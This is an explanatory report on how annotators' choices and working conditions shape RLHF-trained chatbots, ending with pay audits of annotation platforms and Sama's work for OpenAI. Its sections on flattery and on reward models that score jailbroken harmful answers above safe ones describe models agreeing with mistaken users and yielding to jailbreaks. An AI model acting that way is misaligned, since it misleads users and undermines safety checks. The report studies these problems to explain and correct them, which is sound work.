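Given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, Bradley–Terry training provably ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average probability of winning against the other answers. It depends on how often people prefer an answer, regardless of how much it matters to them.

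Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose these users are 80 percent of the total and leaving out the grant is worth 1 point to each of them, while including it is worth 10 points to each of the others. Including it is then worth an average of 2 points per user and leaving it out is worth 0.8, but only 20 percent of users want it included. The reward gap is ln(0.2 ÷ 0.8), or −1.39, so training pushes the chatbot to leave the grant out.

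More comparisons would not solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value of each answer from comparisons alone. A record of users' incomes would reveal the split between the groups, but a developer would still have to ask users how much each answer mattered to them.

The researchers also used a public dataset from Anthropic to examine the effect of different instructions. Annotators had chosen the more helpful answer in one half of the dataset and the less harmful answer in the other. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one.

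| Annotators' instructions | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more helpful answer | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Choose the less harmful answer | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The halves contain different comparisons, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference. Still, a reader who knew only that the developer used "human preference data" could not tell which of these three reward models to expect.

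Developers can detect some hidden context, and reduce some of the harm it causes, without a record of its source. Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, the answers explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness half and 77 percent for the harmlessness half, but only 53 percent for the combined data. The drop shows that something besides the answers influenced the choices, but doesn't identify it. Another version ranked answers by the score at the bottom of their range. After training on the combined data, it ranked the harmful answer higher in only 13.4 percent of cases.

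### The developer's rules

Developers influence preferences by choosing annotators and giving them instructions. Coyne quotes OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, in which the researchers say they were "aligning to our preferences". The researchers wrote the instructions, answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and generally rejected applicants who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. In the worked example, such a test would change the proportions of groups 1 and 2 before training began.

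In the same year, by contrast, Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and did not select them for agreement. The same opinion in a chatbot might therefore reflect the company's views in one case and the annotators' in the other.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) finds that annotation instructions often leave the criteria for a good answer vague, especially when the annotators are experts, so the reward model has to infer those criteria from the annotators' choices. It also warns that even experts may use shortcuts to judge citations. A developer who assumes that the experts checked every source could unknowingly reward answers that only look well referenced.

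### Opinions before and after human feedback

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the US public. The researchers gave the models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and measured how closely the models' answers matched those of 60 demographic groups. A score of 1 means that the model and the group had the same spread of answers. If everyone in a group picks the first of four ordered options and the model always picks the second, the score is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

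The table compares davinci, a model trained only to predict text from the internet, with text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model trained with human feedback. Both are now obsolete.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The later model resembled all four groups less than davinci did, but its match with liberals and high earners fell less than its match with the other two. As a result, it was closer to high earners than to low earners, the reverse of davinci.

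OpenAI reported that the annotators who worked on InstructGPT were mostly young, white or Southeast Asian, and college-educated, and that almost none were 65 or older. Santurkar and colleagues note that the outputs of OpenAI's models trained with human feedback were closest to the views of similar groups, but they decline to conclude that the annotators caused the shift, because OpenAI did not publish the data or details of the annotators behind its commercial models.

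Other results in the study are also reasons for caution. People over 65 were a poor match for all nine models, including those trained only on internet text, so their absence from the InstructGPT team cannot fully explain the mismatch. AI21's model with human feedback resembled the models without it. OpenAI also chose the instructions and training method, so annotators were not the only difference between its two models.

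Scores may have dropped partly because the model's answers became less varied. On most questions text-davinci-003 gave one option a probability above 99 percent, while people in every group disagreed among themselves. For example, its answers showed more than 99 percent approval of Joe Biden. The calculation with beta would lead us to expect this if training turned a majority preference into a near-certain answer. A model can therefore misrepresent a group even when it gives that group's most common answer.

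Newer models' preferences also seem to vary less than people's. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of 21 leading models with about 15,000 people in five countries, in which the models' preferences varied much less. But researchers can rarely compare a newer model's opinions with those of its annotators. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites an analysis which found that developers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

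### Experiments that change the annotators

To show that annotators change a model, researchers have to vary the annotators and keep everything else the same. Ali and colleagues came close. They asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate chatbot answers to questions about gender, then trained seven small models on equal amounts of feedback from different groups. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the results.

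Models trained on women's ratings produced answers that were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those of models trained on men's ratings. Models trained on liberals' feedback scored 4.9 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' feedback, and models trained on white participants' feedback had a similar advantage over those trained on Black participants' feedback. In each case, the group that judged the original answers more harshly produced the better-scoring model. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85 percent of the time, and its standard may have been closer to some groups' standards than to others'.

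The researchers' technical choices often had larger effects than the annotators' demographics. The next table shows how much training reduced toxicity when Ali and colleagues combined the same people's ratings in different ways.

| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 24.2 |
| Average the ratings | 22.9 |
| Take the majority rating | 15.8 |
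| Take one rating at random | 14.6 |
| Keep only answers on which everyone agreed | 3.9 |

Some of these methods also left less training data. Raters disagreed about roughly 85 percent of the 1,761 answers, so the last method kept only about 260. But data volume can't explain all the differences in performance, because averaging worked much better than majority voting even though both leave one rating per answer. An average preserves some information about how divided the raters were.

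The training algorithm also made a large difference. When the researchers trained models to improve on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 15.9 points, while group relative policy optimization reduced it by 2.0 points with the same ratings. A complete record of the annotators would therefore not reveal how strongly their judgments had affected the model.

Sana and colleagues tested whether a more representative group of annotators produces a more representative model. They used existing preferences from PRISM, a dataset whose participants came from many countries. From those participants, they selected 145 people who together matched US adults on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education, using the kind of lottery that selects citizens' assemblies. They trained Meta's Llama models on different versions of the data, then had OpenAI's GPT-5.2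 rank the models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well each followed 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write.

The largest model trained on the 145-person panel beat the one trained on all 1,394 participants in 61.8 percent of comparisons. Representativeness may not be the only reason for this gap. The panel supplied a tenth as much data, so its model was trained on each training comparison about 20 times, and the other model only twice. As a check, Sana and colleagues trained the panel's model for less time, and it still ranked first. But they used only one panel, and another draw could have given a different result. Only 56 of the panel's 145 members were in the US.

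A second comparison used everyone's data but gave more weight to people the lottery was more likely to select. The resulting model won 52.0 percent of the time, with a margin of error of 1.4 points. This version also gave less influence to people who had made many comparisons, so the annotators' demographics may account for only part of an already small advantage. The effect grew with model size, but the largest model in the study had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models.

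*BA-DPO* (2026) isolates the effect of preference data more cleanly by using models that signed their answers with names suggesting a gender or race. Before preference training, the models used each group of names equally often, so any later imbalance had to come from the preferences. In every setting tested, every model trained with standard DPO learned the bias in the preference data.

The paper's own method, BA-DPO, estimates the bias separately and removes most of it, but the developer must first specify which characteristic to check. One version also estimates how much each annotator's bias differs from the shared bias, which needs annotator identifiers. The researchers knew of no public preference dataset that included both identifiers and answers marked by gender or race.

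### Flattery

Chatbots sometimes agree with users who are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. One possible cause is that annotators reward it. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) reports that Sharma and others found people prefer flattering answers to correct ones a significant share of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that some kinds of flattery have become stronger after RLHF, and that earlier researchers suspected preferences for agreeable answers were the cause. But most evaluations only measure how often models flatter users and do not identify the cause.

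The mechanism works only if the model already gives some agreeable answers, which it could have learned from ordinary human writing, and those answers tend to receive higher rewards. Training then makes them more common.

Under the formula with beta, a slight preference could have a large effect. Suppose a model initially agrees with a mistaken user half the time, and annotators choose the agreeable answer in 55 percent of comparisons. The reward gap is 0.20, but with a beta of 0.1 the fully trained model would agree about 88 percent of the time. Few annotators would need to favour flattery consistently, and many might not notice that they had favoured it.

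*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that no amount of preference data can solve sycophancy, because a choice between two answers cannot show whether the annotator liked an answer for its content or for agreeing with them. This is a good reason to doubt that more of the same comparisons would help. It is less convincing as a claim about all preference data, since a developer could tell annotators to check the facts first and give them time to do it. Röttger and colleagues found that detailed instructions can greatly change how people label the same posts. An outsider would need to know the annotators' instructions, expertise and time limits to judge whether they could have recognised a flattering error.

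### Repetitive writing

Chatbots often give similar answers to open-ended requests, such as stories that reuse the same names. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of this similarity to annotators' tendency to prefer familiar text. They call this tendency typicality bias and found it in existing preference datasets.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that annotators favoured answers to which an untuned model assigned a higher probability, even when the alternatives were equally correct. Correctness therefore doesn't fully explain their preference for typical answers. A reward model that learned annotators' preferences perfectly would learn this one too, and more data would not remove it. The paper also finds that repetitive output isn't inevitable, since some models' output is more varied than the human writing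 it is meant to match.

The timing of the loss of variety complicates Zhang and colleagues' explanation. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two related models through the same three training stages: imitation of example answers, DPO and reinforcement learning. One model, Instruct, lost most of its variety during DPO, as that explanation would predict. The other, Think, lost most of its variety while imitating examples, before it learned from any preferences between answers. Reinforcement learning later made Think's answers more varied on some tasks.

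Another possible cause is that models generally have difficulty choosing at random. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to pick among options with equal probability gave the same answer more than 94 percent of the time. The paper traces this to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. This difficulty could make stories repetitive even if annotators had no preference for familiar ones.

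Sometimes a pattern in a model's outputs is already in its training examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno investigated why an openly available model kept writing about lighthouses and a character called Elias. They traced the pattern to 3,053 stories in the data used to train the model after it had learned to predict text. A record of who or what had written those stories might have explained the pattern, whereas records of annotators' preferences would not have.

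## Can a model's behaviour be explained without the record?

Hamilton and Mimno traced the lighthouse stories to particular training examples, which suggests an objection to the argument from explanation. If researchers can find the causes of a model's behaviour in its data or in the model itself, they may not need to know who the annotators were or how they worked.

The objection is stronger for some kinds of explanation than for others. Suppose a chatbot gives needlessly long answers. Someone investigating it could ask three questions:

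- Which mechanism computed the output? Part of the reward model might respond to length.
- Which data produced that mechanism? Annotators might have chosen the longer answer in thousands of comparisons.
- Why were the data like that? The guidelines might have asked for thorough answers, the annotators might have liked long ones, or they might have been too rushed to read closely.

Existing methods reveal a good deal about mechanisms and something about data, but much less about the reasons for the data.

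### Tracing an output to its training data

Training-data attribution, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines it, estimates how a model's output would change if a developer removed a training example or changed its weight. Retraining the model without the example would answer this directly, but the developer would have to retrain once for every example. Influence functions estimate the answer from a model that already exists:

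influence of a training example on an output = (gradient for the output) × H⁻¹ × (gradient for the example)

A gradient lists how a small change in each of the model's internal settings would affect its error on one item. If two gradients point in similar directions, training on one item also improves the model on the other. H describes how sharply the error changes around the current settings. Researchers have to approximate H for large models, which have too many settings to calculate it exactly.

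Leaving H aside, suppose a model has only two internal numbers and the gradient for a long answer is (2, 1). A training example with gradient (3, 1) has an influence of 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, so it made the long answer more likely. An example with gradient (−1, 1) has an influence of −1, so it made the long answer slightly less likely.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether such scores identify the right examples. They trained one small language model on a collection of text and another on the same text without any sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern. If only the first model handled the pattern correctly, it had evidently learned the pattern from the removed sentences, which should therefore have high influence scores. They repeated the test with facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland.

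With the best of three approximations, 86 percent of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the right pattern for phrases like "there are few cars", but only 30 percent did for words like "himself". For facts, the figure was at most 35 percent. An ordinary keyword search found the "himself" sentences perfectly.

Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant, since a model may learn something about "the boy hurt himself" from "the boy hurt his knee". But Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken attributions could lead to "unwarranted blame", which could fall on an annotator if a developer wrongly linked their labels to a harmful answer. The study's models were small and trained on ordinary text, so error rates may differ for preference data.

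Influence scores can also poorly predict what happens when a developer changes the data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects. One difficulty is redundancy. If thousands of annotators chose long answers, removing any one choice would change almost nothing, although together the choices taught the model to write at length.

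In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to preference labels. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and reversed 6.56 percent of the labels to favour longer answers. They also prepared a separate set of comparisons in which the better answer was short. They treated training labels as suspect if they made a reward model perform worse on that set.

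The method ranked a reversed label as more suspicious than an unaltered one about 80 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. For labels reversed to favour flattery, it did so about 71 percent of the time. The researchers then searched the original data, before any labels were reversed. Reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random.

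This is good evidence that attribution can find questionable labels without information about the annotators. However, Min and colleagues had to decide which bias to look for and build a set of examples without that bias. When they took those examples from a different dataset, the 80 percent figure fell to 62 percent. A reviewer's verdict also doesn't explain why the annotator made the original choice. Anthropic had mostly let its workers decide what "helpful" meant, so some of the 47 labels may reflect a sincere preference for longer answers and others may be hurried guesses.

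Finding and removing suspect labels may not improve a model much. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* reports that filtering a preference dataset by influence and retraining raised a reward model's accuracy by only 1.5 percent.

### Inspecting the reward model

Another approach is to study what a reward model scores highly. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models score every token (a word or word fragment) in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This exhaustive search could reveal biases that nobody had thought to test for.

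The researchers also compared the models' rankings of more than 7,000 people, things and concepts with votes from a website where visitors rank such items. "Black people" ranked about 203rd among the website's users, who were not a representative sample, and about 6,591st among the models. Training against harmful answers may have taught the models to avoid any mention of certain groups, but the study did not test this. Christian and colleagues say that poor documentation of training data and processes makes it hard to trace such behaviour to a developer's particular choices.

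A reward model's bias may not come from the annotators at all. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already learned from a vast amount of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on identical preferences with identical settings. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher, while the Gemma versions ranked words about love and relationships higher.

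With about 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed early in training but did not close. It took roughly 100,000 to bring the two close together. Reward models built from a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that much training. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, also found that they slightly favoured text written by the language model they were built from, whatever preference data they were trained on.

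Even a complete annotation record would not explain these differences, because the annotations were the same. Someone who saw only the Llama version might wrongly conclude that its annotators were individualists. The researchers could identify the language model as the cause because they changed it and kept the preferences fixed.

Other methods look for the features of an answer that determine its score. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can trace a score to a handful of these features. *RewardExplainer* (2026) learns explanations from how the score responds to changes in an answer, then uses them to create training data that counteracts biases. For the long-winded chatbot, such methods might show that length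 itself raised the score, but they could not show whether the client had asked for long answers.

### Recovering the annotators' criteria

Some researchers work backwards from annotators' choices to the principles that might explain them. According to Findeis and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, a short list of such principles can help developers notice annotators' biases. A language model reads pairs of answers and proposes principles that would account for the choices. The software groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and drops those that do badly in testing. *Inverse Constitutional AI* judges the final list by how well a language model can reproduce the annotators' choices from it:

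agreement = comparisons on which the model makes the annotators' choice ÷ all comparisons

Suppose that the principle "select the longer response" matches 700 of 1,000 choices made by annotators. "Select the more detailed response" might do equally well, since detailed answers tend to be long. High agreement shows that a principle predicts the choices, but the annotators may never have seen it or thought of it. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) adds conditions and exceptions to principles that often predict the wrong choice. This could improve agreement, but it would not show that the annotators had followed the refined principles.

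In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven feedback datasets without specifying criteria in advance. For each dataset, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between paired answers and had a language model describe the features it found. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after accounting for length. Predictions based on about four active features per comparison achieved roughly two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing.

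Some annotators had also written down why they preferred an answer. In 60.4 percent of cases, at least one of the four features matched the written reason, compared with 33.3 percent for four features chosen at random from the inactive ones. The method therefore recovers many of the annotators' stated reasons but misses many others.

The criteria differed sharply between datasets. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points on LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots. In Anthropic's data, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. A developer who combined the two datasets would train a model on contradictory ideas of a good answer.

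Movva and colleagues then corrected the data without investigating the voters. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena comparisons in which users had most clearly rejected a refusal, and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent, with no clear loss on other abilities. This is probably the best evidence for the objection. A developer who has decided that a preference is unwanted may be able to remove its effects without knowing where it came from.

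A recovered criterion can easily mislead. In another example, from a dataset called Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. When the researchers read the conversations, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the user's question. It was less likely that the annotators cared little about the environment, since 75 percent of them had described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A developer who assumed they were hostile to environmentalism might have recruited different annotators, but the unsuitable answers would have remained.

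The answers annotators choose between also limit the preferences they can express. Annotators for Community Alignment and PRISM received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from many different models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to respond. Community Alignment had one model write answers with diverse values, so its answers differed more in content. If the answers in every pair express the same political values, the labels cannot show annotators' political preferences.

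### Finding groups among annotators

If a dataset has annotator identifiers, researchers can look for differences between annotators without knowing anything else about them. A divided group can produce the same totals as a group with a mild shared preference, as in the reward-gap example, but the pattern of each person's choices will differ between the two groups.

Movva and colleagues used the identifiers in Community Alignment to estimate how strongly each annotator responded to each feature. Annotators differed most in whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists. They generally disliked paragraphs, but an estimated 18 percent preferred them. Using up to 16 conversations from each person, the researchers could predict that person's other choices slightly better than by assuming everyone had the same preferences.

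The 18 percent comes from a model in which individual preferences follow a bell curve around the average, so it does not show that annotators formed two distinct groups. A search for clusters might find some, but it could not explain them. Annotators who prefer lists might share a culture, have worked for the same vendor, or have received a different version of the guidelines. Movva and colleagues could test for differences by country, gender and politics because the dataset included those facts. Finding groups therefore requires annotator identifiers, and interpreting the groups requires more of the annotation record.

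### The same label for different reasons

Suppose these methods all work well on the long-winded chatbot. An investigator finds that length raises the reward, identifies the comparisons responsible, and confirms that annotators consistently chose longer answers. To choose a remedy, the investigator still needs to know why the annotators chose them.

If the client's guidelines told annotators to reward thoroughness, the client should rewrite the guidelines and have the answers labelled again. More careful annotators following the old guidelines would only apply the unwanted rule more consistently. If the annotators sincerely liked long answers, the client has to decide whose preferences should count, and may need a different mix of people. If they were working too fast to read both answers and used length as a shortcut, the client should give them more time and replace the rushed labels, because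 new guidelines would do little for people who had no time to apply them.

Whether a label counts as a mistake also depends on which of Coyne's three roles the annotators had. Coyne argues that each role calls for different people and questions.

| Annotators' role | Suitable people | Suitable question |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | Those likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? |
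| Supply evidence about facts | Those with relevant knowledge | Is this answer true, given what you know? |
| Supply evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or good judges of its views | Would most people find this offensive? |
| Hold authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to give this answer? |

An annotator may honestly prefer a long answer that the designers dislike. The designers can correct this label if it was meant to extend their own judgment, but if it was meant as evidence of what users like, correcting it would falsify the evidence. Similarly, reversing LMArena users' votes against refusals would be a routine correction if the users stood in for the designers, but it would overrule the public if the users had authority.

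The finished labels look the same in all these cases, so Coyne had to infer the roles from companies' published accounts of how they selected, instructed and checked annotators. In 2022, for example, Google DeepMind asked annotators whether answers broke specific rules, such as a ban on offering financial advice. Coyne classifies this as supplying evidence.

Even published instructions may leave the annotator's role unclear. OpenAI told the InstructGPT annotators to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but an annotator could reasonably have wondered whether to apply the company's standards, the community's or their own. Anthropic's researchers discussed hard cases with their workers in a chat channel, which may have made the workers' judgments less independent. Coyne warns that a company could present its model as reflecting the judgment of experts or the public while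 keeping control of the results, and so appear less responsible for any harm. Access to the selection criteria and guidelines would help outsiders detect this.

The objection is therefore right that explaining a model does not require knowing everything about the workers. Their names are irrelevant, and their pay matters only if it affected who took part or how they worked. A record of the guidelines, selection criteria and time allowed is much harder to replace, because several combinations of them could have produced the same labels.

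### Testing the explanation

A record gives investigators hypotheses, but it does not establish a cause. It might show that the guidelines asked for thorough answers and that annotators had only 30 seconds for each comparison. Either could explain the preference for longer answers, and so could the annotators' own taste. For Coyne, it is an open question how many problems, including flattery and bias, come from giving annotators the wrong role or an inconsistent one.

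A client could separate the possible causes by randomly dividing similar annotators into four groups and having them all judge the same answers. Two groups would use the original guidelines and two would use revised ones. Within each pair, one group would have 30 seconds and the other several minutes. If the preference for long answers faded only when people had more time, haste would be the likely cause. If it persisted in all four groups, the client could reasonably suspect the annotators' taste or something about the answers.

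This comparison would explain the labels but not the chatbot's behaviour. To explain that, the developer would have to train the same language model on each set of labels and compare the results, ideally several times because training involves some chance. Starting from different language models would make it hard to separate the effects of the labels from inherited preferences like those Christian and colleagues found. Repeated training is expensive for a large model, and a smaller one may respond differently to the same labels.

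The experiment also depends on the record. A client that had lost the original guidelines and time limits could still collect new labels and see that they differed from the old ones, but it could not tell which change in the annotators' instructions or conditions caused the difference.

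## What does an audit of annotators' working conditions need to know?

To judge how companies treat annotators, an auditor must find out who employs them, what they earn for all the hours they work, and what they can do when a client rejects their work or sends them distressing material. Most of what outsiders know about these conditions comes from journalists, researchers and the workers.

### The facts and who holds them

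| What the auditor must establish | Who is likely to have the evidence |
|---|---|
| Employer: who hired the annotator, and which companies stand between that firm and the client | Each company has its own contracts; the annotator may know only the name of a website |
| Country: where the annotator lives, and whose law governs the contract | The vendor |
| Pay: the rate, bonuses and deductions, and the amount the annotator received | The vendor's payroll and the annotator's payslips; the client may know only what it paid the vendor |
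| Time: hours on paid tasks, and unpaid hours of searching, waiting, training and redoing work | The vendor's software for time on tasks; often only the annotator for the rest |
| Harmful material: what the annotator saw, for how long, and with what warning and support | The client for the material; the vendor for shifts and counselling |
| Appeals: the reasons for rejections and suspensions, who reviewed them, and whether the annotator got the money back | The client and the vendor |

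The auditor then needs a standard to compare these facts with. One comes from Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin that rates online platforms and outsourcing firms. Where a platform pays by the task, Fairwork requires that the vast majority of workers earn at least their local minimum wage after costs. Before accepting a task, workers must also receive a reasonable estimate of how long it will take. Fairwork counts the unpaid hours people spend applying for jobs as working time.

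The legal minimum wage depends on the country and the contract. The $1.70 an hour that annotators earned in Buenos Aires was lawful there but would be far below the legal minimum for most employees in the US. But US minimum-wage law does not protect independent contractors, so an auditor needs to know whether an American annotator is an employee or a contractor, as well as what they earn per hour.

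### A pay audit, step by step

Suppose a platform pays $0.30 for a task and estimates that each one takes six minutes. An annotator can finish ten in an hour, which looks like $3.00. But the client rejects 10 percent of the tasks and pays nothing for them. For every hour of tasks, the annotator also spends 20 unpaid minutes looking for work and reading instructions. The calculation is:

real hourly pay = (price × tasks per hour × share accepted) ÷ (1 + unpaid hours per hour of tasks)

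= ($0.30 × 10 × 0.9) ÷ (1 + 20/60) = $2.70 ÷ 1.33, or about $2.03

| Information the auditor has | Apparent hourly pay |
|---|---|
| Price and estimated time | $3.00 |
| Price, estimated time and rejections | $2.70 |
| All of these and unpaid time | $2.03 |

If the local minimum wage were $2.50, the platform would meet it under the first two calculations but not the third. The client and the platform could supply all the data for the first two. The third depends on how long people browse for tasks, which the platform may not record, so the auditor might have to ask the annotators or have them keep a diary.

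The estimate of six minutes needs checking too. If the tasks take eight, pay falls to about $1.52. An average can also hide slower workers who earn much less than their colleagues for the same tasks. To apply Fairwork's test, an auditor would need each worker's times and earnings.

Hara and colleagues published the best-known measurement of this kind in 2018. They analysed 3.8 million tasks done by 2,676 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and estimated a median wage of about $2 an hour. The result depended on how they counted time spent searching for tasks and time spent on work that people abandoned or clients rejected. A letter described by UCLA Anderson Review put the median at $1.77. Wages on the platform may have changed since, but the method is still the right one because it measures what people did instead of relying on advertised prices.

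### The latest ratings of online platforms

Fairwork (2025) rated 16 platforms in its *Cloudwork Ratings*. It gives up to two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. It drew its evidence from public documents, the platforms' managers and a survey of 776 workers in 100 countries. The table shows the results for six platforms that offer annotation or recruit people for AI research, and lists four of the ten points separately.

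| Platform | Total out of 10 | Pays for all completed work | Pays the local minimum wage | Limits health and safety risks | Has a fair appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Appen | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Remotasks | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clickworker | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upwork | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A zero means that Fairwork lacked enough evidence to award the point, and does not prove that the platform broke the standard. Sometimes a zero results from the scoring rules. Appen supplied evidence of a minimum-wage policy but could not earn the second point for pay because it had not earned the first.

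Appen and Scale AI have since defended their pay to the Dutch research organisation SOMO. According to Silva, in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Appen said that new rates ensure all its workers earn at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage. Scale AI said that safeguards on Remotasks do the same, and called Fairwork's evaluation too subjective. Both companies could settle whether their workers earn the minimum wage by giving an independent auditor each worker's working times and payments.

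Auditors should also treat high scores with some caution. Elharefa, an Egyptian freelance platform, rose from 1 point to 8 after it made 14 changes to its terms and policies, but Fairwork acknowledges that someone still has to check how these rules work in practice. Workers may not know what the rules offer them. Half the platforms earned the point for appeals, yet 40 percent of the people surveyed did not know about any appeals process. Almost a third had at some time not been paid for their work. Fairwork did not design the survey to be representative, so these figures do not show how common the problems are among all platform workers.

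### OpenAI, Sama and a disputed wage

In January 2023, TIME magazine published an investigation of annotators' pay, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023). Perrigo examined hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four employees of Sama, an American outsourcing firm with an office in Nairobi. From November 2021, OpenAI had sent Sama tens of thousands of passages of text, some describing child abuse, murder and torture. About three dozen workers labelled the passages so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT.

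OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour, of which the workers took home about $1.32 to $2. Sama disputed this and other parts of the workers' account.

| Point in dispute | TIME's documents and interviews | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two of the four said Sama offered only group sessions | Individual and group sessions, with therapists available at any time |

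Sama said that the $12.50 contract rate also covered infrastructure, benefits, team leaders and the people who checked the labels, so the difference between that rate and the $1.32 wage was not all profit. An auditor would need the project's accounts to work out how much was. It is also hard to judge from these figures whether the wage was legal. The minimum for a Nairobi receptionist was $1.52 an hour at the time, but legal minimums usually apply before tax, and TIME reported pay after tax. Sama did not say which jobs earned close to $3.74.

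The disagreement over workload matters because some passages were well over 1,000 words long. A worker would have had just over two minutes per passage at 250 passages a shift, and almost eight minutes at 70. The software that delivered the passages could probably have shown which figure was right.

OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It had understood that workers could refuse material without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure, but a client can sincerely believe such things without ever checking them.

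In one document, a worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story with ambiguous consent counted as sexual violence, but the document contains no answer. Without a recorded answer, the reason for a label can be lost. A log of such exchanges would help explain the labels and show an auditor how much guidance workers received while they read this material.

Sama ended its work for OpenAI in early 2022, eight months ahead of schedule. It said OpenAI had asked for some illegal categories of images in a separate pilot project. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never intended to collect images of child abuse. Ending the work protected the labellers from the harmful material but reduced their income. Most moved to other projects and lost a bonus of about $70 a month for explicit content, and some lost their jobs.

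### Two audits of Sama

Sama invited Fairwork to assess its East African offices in 2023. Its score was initially zero out of ten, but rose to five after Sama supplied more evidence and made 24 changes or promises. Sama scored three points in the follow-up, described in *AI Supply Chain Assessment: Sama* (Fairwork, 2025).

This time, Sama did not allow visits to its offices or a survey of the whole workforce, so Fairwork found 32 current and recent workers through unions, other organisations and social media. They said that correcting earlier tasks, attending meetings and going to wellness sessions were compulsory but could fall outside their paid hours. An auditor could not have learned this from a payslip. In response, Sama changed its overtime policy to count such activities as paid time, and Fairwork accepted the change as enough for the minimum-wage point.

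Sama did not earn the point for a living wage, which should cover a basic but decent life for workers and their dependants. It had raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings, or about $238, but its calculation left out the cost of dependants' food.

In 2023 Fairwork gave credit for promises, but in 2025 it counted them only if they had led to concrete improvements, so the drop from five to three doesn't show that conditions became worse. Fairwork could not confirm that Sama had kept seven of its original 24 promises. Some workers feared they would lose their next contract if they complained, which may have discouraged others from talking to the researchers. Visits and a company-wide survey would have given a better idea of how widespread the problems were.

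### The lawsuits in Kenya

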